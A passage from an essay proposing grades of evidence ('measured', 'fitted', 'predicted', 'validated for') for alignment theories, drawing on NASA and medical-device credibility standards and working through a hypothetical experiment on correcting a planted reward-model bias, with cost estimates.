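| 4 | Researchers have measured assumptions in trained models | "measured", with the assumptions named | Those models meet those assumptions, within a stated error | The theorem's conclusion, while other assumptions remain unmeasured |
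| 5 | Researchers have fitted the theory's parameters to trained models | "fitted" | Estimates for very similar models and tasks | The claim that the theory explains the data |
| 6 | The theorist fixed a numerical prediction in advance, and trained models met it | "predicted" | The theory was accurate, within a stated error, under the tested conditions | The same accuracy under other conditions |
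| 7 | Predictions held across model families and sizes, a rival theory did worse, and experimenters found where the predictions start to fail | "validated for", followed by the domain | Reliance on the theory inside that domain, if the error is tolerable | Any use beyond the point of failure |

Several papers would have to change their wording. Caprio and colleagues say that an experiment "validates empirically" one of their theorems, but the experiment wouldn't count even as "verified", because they seem to have computed the wrong bound. Kwa and colleagues could say "measured" about the tails of reward models' scores, but not about the tails of the errors. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-$n$ sampling comes close to "predicted", but they didn't say in advance how large an error they would accept.

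Engineers would use the word "validation" for the comparison at grade 6. The scale does not use it until grade 7 because many readers take "validated" to mean that a theory is safe to use.

"Fitted" needs its own grade because a good fit looks much like a successful test. In *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, Oberkampf and Trucano (2007) write that when a simulation disagrees with an experiment, analysts often tune the parameters, change the model's assumptions or blame the experimentalists. They consider tuning a practical way to predict cases very similar to the data, but say it rarely addresses a model's underlying weaknesses, because so many approximations could have caused the disagreement.

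Two papers from outside alignment theory show how to report predictions at grade 6. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares the internal representations of different models, includes a table of every preregistered prediction with its outcome, and labels analyses that its authors thought of afterwards. They published most of their frozen plans but are withholding ten files for now, so readers can't yet check everything. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) discloses that its authors had already seen published values for one of their models when they registered their predictions. It also reports a prediction that clearly failed. The authors expected instruction-tuned models to be more likely than base models to pass one of their controls, but none of the three instruction-tuned models passed.

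### Why the grades aren't a ladder

A higher grade isn't always stronger evidence. Suppose a theorem has a sound proof and one doubtful assumption, which a reader thinks is 20% likely to hold. Measuring the assumption would give a positive result 90% of the time if it holds and 10% of the time if it doesn't, so a positive result raises the reader's confidence to 69%. Suppose instead that someone fits the theory's curve to data, and that the fit is certain to succeed if the assumption holds but 80% likely to succeed if it doesn't. A successful fit raises the reader's confidence only to 24%, although "fitted" is a grade above "measured".

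Theories can also skip grades. An empirical law can make successful predictions without a proof, and a worst-case guarantee may have no parameters to fit. Authors should therefore report each grade separately, for example "proved, two of four assumptions measured, no predictions tested", rather than only the highest.

NASA takes the same approach in its standard for models and simulations, which advises against combining the scores for different factors because the factors are largely independent. But the standard doesn't allow a model to score above level 1 for validation until someone has checked that its concepts suit the problem. The equivalent for an alignment theory would be to check the proof and definitions before running experiments. The corrected definition of stability in prover–estimator debate illustrates this precaution.

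### Schemes that tie evidence to the stakes

The scale describes the evidence but doesn't determine how much of it a decision needs. Engineers settle that by rating the stakes first.

For medical devices, they can use ASME's V&V 40 standard, which Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, explain step by step. A team first states the question it needs to answer and the context of use, meaning the model's exact role alongside other evidence such as animal tests. It then rates the model's risk, which combines its influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. The risk determines how high the team sets its goals on 13 credibility factors:

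| Category | Factors |
|---|---|
| Verification | Software quality assurance, numerical code verification, discretization error, solver error, user error |
| Validation | Model form, model inputs, test samples, test conditions, equivalence of inputs, comparison of outputs |
| Applicability | Relevance of the measured quantities, relevance of the validation work to the context of use |

Santiago, Butakoff and colleagues (2022), in *Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan*, applied the standard to a model of blood flow in a heart with an implanted pump. They rated the consequences of a wrong answer as high, because it could contribute to a patient's death. They rated the model's influence as low, because the pump would still have to go through animal and clinical trials. Together these ratings gave a risk of 3 out of 5, so they set mostly medium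 goals. On numerical code verification, they aimed for a C and achieved a D, the top grade. On the number of test samples, they aimed for and achieved an A, the lowest grade, because they had only one physical sample, a silicone ventricle.

NASA rates a model's influence on a decision and the consequences of a mistake on separate scales from 1 to 5. Influence gets the highest rating, "controlling", when the model is the only information available for the decision. A controlling model must fully comply with the standard if a mistake would have even moderate consequences, but a model with negligible influence never has to.

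NASA then scores the model from 0 to 4 on five factors: the origin of its data, verification, validation, technical review and management of the development process. It scores each use of the model separately on six more: how well the use matches the model's permitted uses, the origin of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty, sensitivity to the inputs, technical review and management. The validation levels are easy to adapt to a theory about a deployed AI agent, but NASA didn't write the counterparts in the last column.

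| Level | What NASA requires for validation | Counterpart for a theory about a deployed agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing (insufficient evidence) | A toy simulation alone |
| 1 | The conceptual model suits the intended use | Evidence that the theory's assumptions describe such agents |
| 2 | Results agree with measurements from a representative system | Tests on small open models |
| 3 | Results agree with measurements from the real system in a representative environment | Tests on the agent itself in a sandbox |
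| 4 | Results agree with measurements from the real system in its operating environment, over its full range of use | Measurements of the agent at work |

Researchers in other fields have borrowed these schemes. *Adapting modeling and simulation credibility standards to computational systems biology* considers both NASA's and ASME's for models of living cells. Alignment researchers would have to adapt them further, because nobody can run bench tests on an AI that doesn't exist yet. V&V 40 implicitly assumes that engineers can run new, well-controlled bench tests, as ICCVAM's *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (2024) points out.

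Safety cases, such as the one based on debate, have no standard list of factors or levels. The strength of evidence they need depends on how much risk society will accept. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites thresholds of one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft and one in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. By the rule of three, showing that an aircraft meets its threshold by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. A safety case therefore has to combine tests with an argument about why failures are rare, and an alignment theorem could supply part of that argument.

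The same reasoning suggests that the required grade should rise with how much a decision relies on the theory. A funder deciding whether to support a year of research on a theory could reasonably accept "illustrated". A company that adds a guardrail to several other safeguards should want the theory's main assumptions measured in its own agent. If the guardrail is the only thing preventing serious harm, its influence is controlling, and the company should require "validated for" with a domain that covers the agent's work.

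### A worked design

This example takes a hypothetical theory up to the top grade. All of its numbers are invented.

A developer trains a reward model on cheap comparisons from an AI labeller, which is biased on a known share $\alpha$ of prompts. The developer then pays experts to check a random sample of comparisons, and trains the reward model further on the experts' choices. According to the theory, the number of expert-checked comparisons needed is

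$$n = \frac{K\,\ln(b/t)}{\alpha\,(2q-1)^2}.$$

Here $b$ is how often the reward model prefers the worse answer on affected prompts before the correction, $t$ is the target for that rate, and $q$ is the probability that an expert picks the better answer. $K$ is the number of error-free comparisons on affected prompts that cuts the bias by a factor of about 2.7. The theory assumes that each such comparison removes the same fraction of the remaining bias, and that comparisons on other prompts don't reduce it.

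Gaikwad gives an upper bound of similar form for a learner with an oracle, and proposes checking the dependence on $1/\alpha$ in a synthetic environment. Any smaller number would satisfy an upper bound, so the hypothetical theory has to give an exact number. The experimenter also has to test the theory on trained models.

The experimenter trains a reward model to favour answers that agree with users' mistakes. Each training prompt asks a factual question with a known answer and comes with one correct answer and one wrong one. In 5% of the prompts, the user mentions a mistaken belief, and the experimenter labels the answer that agrees with it as better. The other labels favour the correct answer, apart from occasional random mistakes.

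**Measuring the parameters.** The experimenter estimates each parameter on data that plays no part in the final test:

- **$K$:** On a different set of questions, the experimenter plants the bias in 20% of prompts and corrects it using the known answers instead of experts. This takes 416 comparisons to bring the bias from 80% to 20%, so $K$ is 60.
- **$q$:** Experts judge 400 pairs with known answers and are right 90% of the time.
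- **$b$:** On 1,000 reserved prompts with the bias, the reward model prefers the wrong answer 80% of the time.

**Making the prediction.** With a target of 20%, the theory gives

$$n = \frac{60 \times \ln 4}{0.05 \times 0.8^2} \approx 2{,}600.$$

About 130 of these comparisons fall on affected prompts.

**Choosing rivals.** One rival comes from *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studies the similar problem of combining a few human labels with many from a biased AI labeller. The paper proves that, outside a special case, the variance of any unbiased correction shrinks no faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of human labels, however many AI labels there are. This suggests that the correction may have to stand out against noise from all the comparisons, including those on unaffected prompts. Halving $\alpha$ would then halve the signal without reducing the noise, so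 the developer would need four times as many comparisons.

A second rival account is that expert labels only have to outweigh the biased ones. Halving $\alpha$ halves the number of biased labels, but it also halves the number of expert checks that fall on affected prompts. The two effects cancel, so under this account $n$ stays the same.

After the same allowance for experts' mistakes, all three theories agree that a bias in 20% of prompts needs 650 comparisons. They disagree sharply at 5%:

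| Theory | Comparisons needed at 5% | Increase from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical theory | 2,600 | 4 times |
| Noise from all prompts | 10,400 | 16 times |
| Outweighing the biased labels | 650 | None |

These figures are for a model with 3 billion parameters. The experimenter repeats the procedure on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from the same family, and on models with 1 and 8 billion from another, estimating $K$ and $b$ for each. The experimenter trains each model eight times at each of six sample sizes, doubling from 325 to 10,400 comparisons, with a new random seed for every run. Experts check eight separate sets of 10,400 comparisons, one for each run at a given sample size, so that those runs are independent. The smaller samples come from these sets, and all the models use the same eight sets. The experimenter then estimates how many comparisons it took for the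 bias to fall to 20%.

The measure of error is the ratio of the measured number of comparisons to the predicted number. Suppose the number needed varies by 30% between runs. Averaging over eight runs leaves an uncertainty of about 11% in both the measurement and $K$. The uncertainty in $q$ adds 7.5%. Combining these as engineers combine the terms of $u_{\text{val}}$ gives about 17%, so a correct prediction should be within a factor of 1.4 of the measurement 95% of the time.

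The experimenter announces before the test that the prediction fails if the measured number is below 1,730 or above 3,900, a factor of 1.5 either side of the predicted value. A correct theory would fail by chance about 2% of the time, and neither rival would have a realistic chance of producing a result between those limits. A measured value of 6,000 would count against all three theories. A model that hasn't reached the target after 10,400 comparisons counts as a failure, so the experimenter can't drop it as missing data. The experimenter can exclude only models that never learned the planted bias, and must do so before using any expert comparisons.

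If the 3-billion-parameter model passes, the theorist can write "predicted". For the top grade, at least five of the six models have to pass, and the experimenter has to find where the theory fails. The experimenter could keep lowering $\alpha$, or remove the user's stated belief from the affected prompts so that the reward model has no obvious way to tell them from the others. If the prediction failed without the stated belief, the theorist could write "validated for planted biases with a visible cue, in reward models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters".

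A natural bias would be a harder test because the experimenter would have to estimate the affected share instead of choosing it. Frankel and colleagues note, for example, that AI judges often favour long or sycophantic answers. If experts rechecked 2,000 comparisons and found the bias in 100, the estimate would be 5% with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, which would raise the uncertainty in the comparison from 17% to about 20%. Even a successful test would not show whether an assistant trained with the corrected reward model behaves any better.

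### What the standard would cost

Theorists who might worry that a standard like this would stifle early work could still publish a theorem with no experiments and describe it only as "proved". The 2018 theory of debate came with a proof about idealized debaters and a simple experiment on images of handwritten digits, and it was still worth publishing because it gave later researchers something to test and repair. Viceconti and colleagues similarly say that verification and validation should aim to be rigorous enough for a model's use, rather than as rigorous as possible.

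The worry is partly justified. Reviewers may come to prefer theories that are easy to test. A theory about superhuman AI can't reach the top grade for the systems it is about, so it would get a lower grade than a less important theory about chatbots. That grade would describe the evidence fairly, but funders should remember that it doesn't measure a theory's importance.

Computing power is less of an obstacle than it seems, at least for the middle grades. Frankel and colleagues' largest experiments used a model with 3 billion parameters, and the language models in *From Plato to Aristotle* had 0.56 to 7.1 billion. The worked design needs 672 training runs, counting those that plant the bias. At an invented average of three GPU-hours per run and $2.50 per GPU-hour, the runs would cost about $5,000. The design also needs 83,600 expert judgements, counting the 400 used to estimate $q$. At $5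 each, these would cost $418,000, so nearly all the money would go to the experts. A theorist who can't afford them could start by adding random mistakes to known answers, although real experts' mistakes may not be random.

A theorist with no budget could publish a prediction, fixed in advance, for someone else to test. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) provides one benchmark for this, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. The task is to predict whether training a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common. The paper's own forecaster does well above chance without access to the model. A theory of why training causes misalignment ought to do better, provided the theorist commits to the forecasts before seeing the outcomes.

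Meeting the top grade can be expensive. Santiago and colleagues' plan for the heart pump took more than 100 core-years of computing in about three weeks, the equivalent of running some 1,700 processor cores nonstop. If a theory's application domain is the largest commercial models, only their developers can run the tests. Theorists can still specify the tests, and a company that wants to rely on the theory has a reason to pay for them.

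The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers will turn the scale into a checklist, because they probably will. Checklists can be useful. NASA's (2026) handbook to its standard cites a study in which surgical checklists were associated with fewer deaths and complications, and it provides a worksheet for modellers, with a warning that the worksheet isn't comprehensive. But "assumptions measured" is less definite than a surgeon's "counted the sponges", because it could refer to one trivial assumption out of five. Authors should have to name each assumption and say which ones nobody has measured.

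The medical-device standard relies on judgement to avoid this problem. According to *Credibility assessment of patient-specific computational modeling*, users have to define the grades for each factor themselves. In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, the modellers used professional judgement to choose and justify their goals. Relying on judgement makes box-ticking harder, but it also lets people set goals they already know they can meet. In *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, Blattnig, Green and colleagues separate the rigour a decision requires from the rigour the modellers achieved. For an alignment theory, the person making the decision could set the required rigour before the theorist reports what was achieved.

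NASA gives its highest score for technical review only when independent reviewers have reproduced the results. A conference could ask less of its reviewers by having one of them check whether the paper contains evidence for the strongest word in its abstract, and ask the authors for a weaker word if it doesn't.
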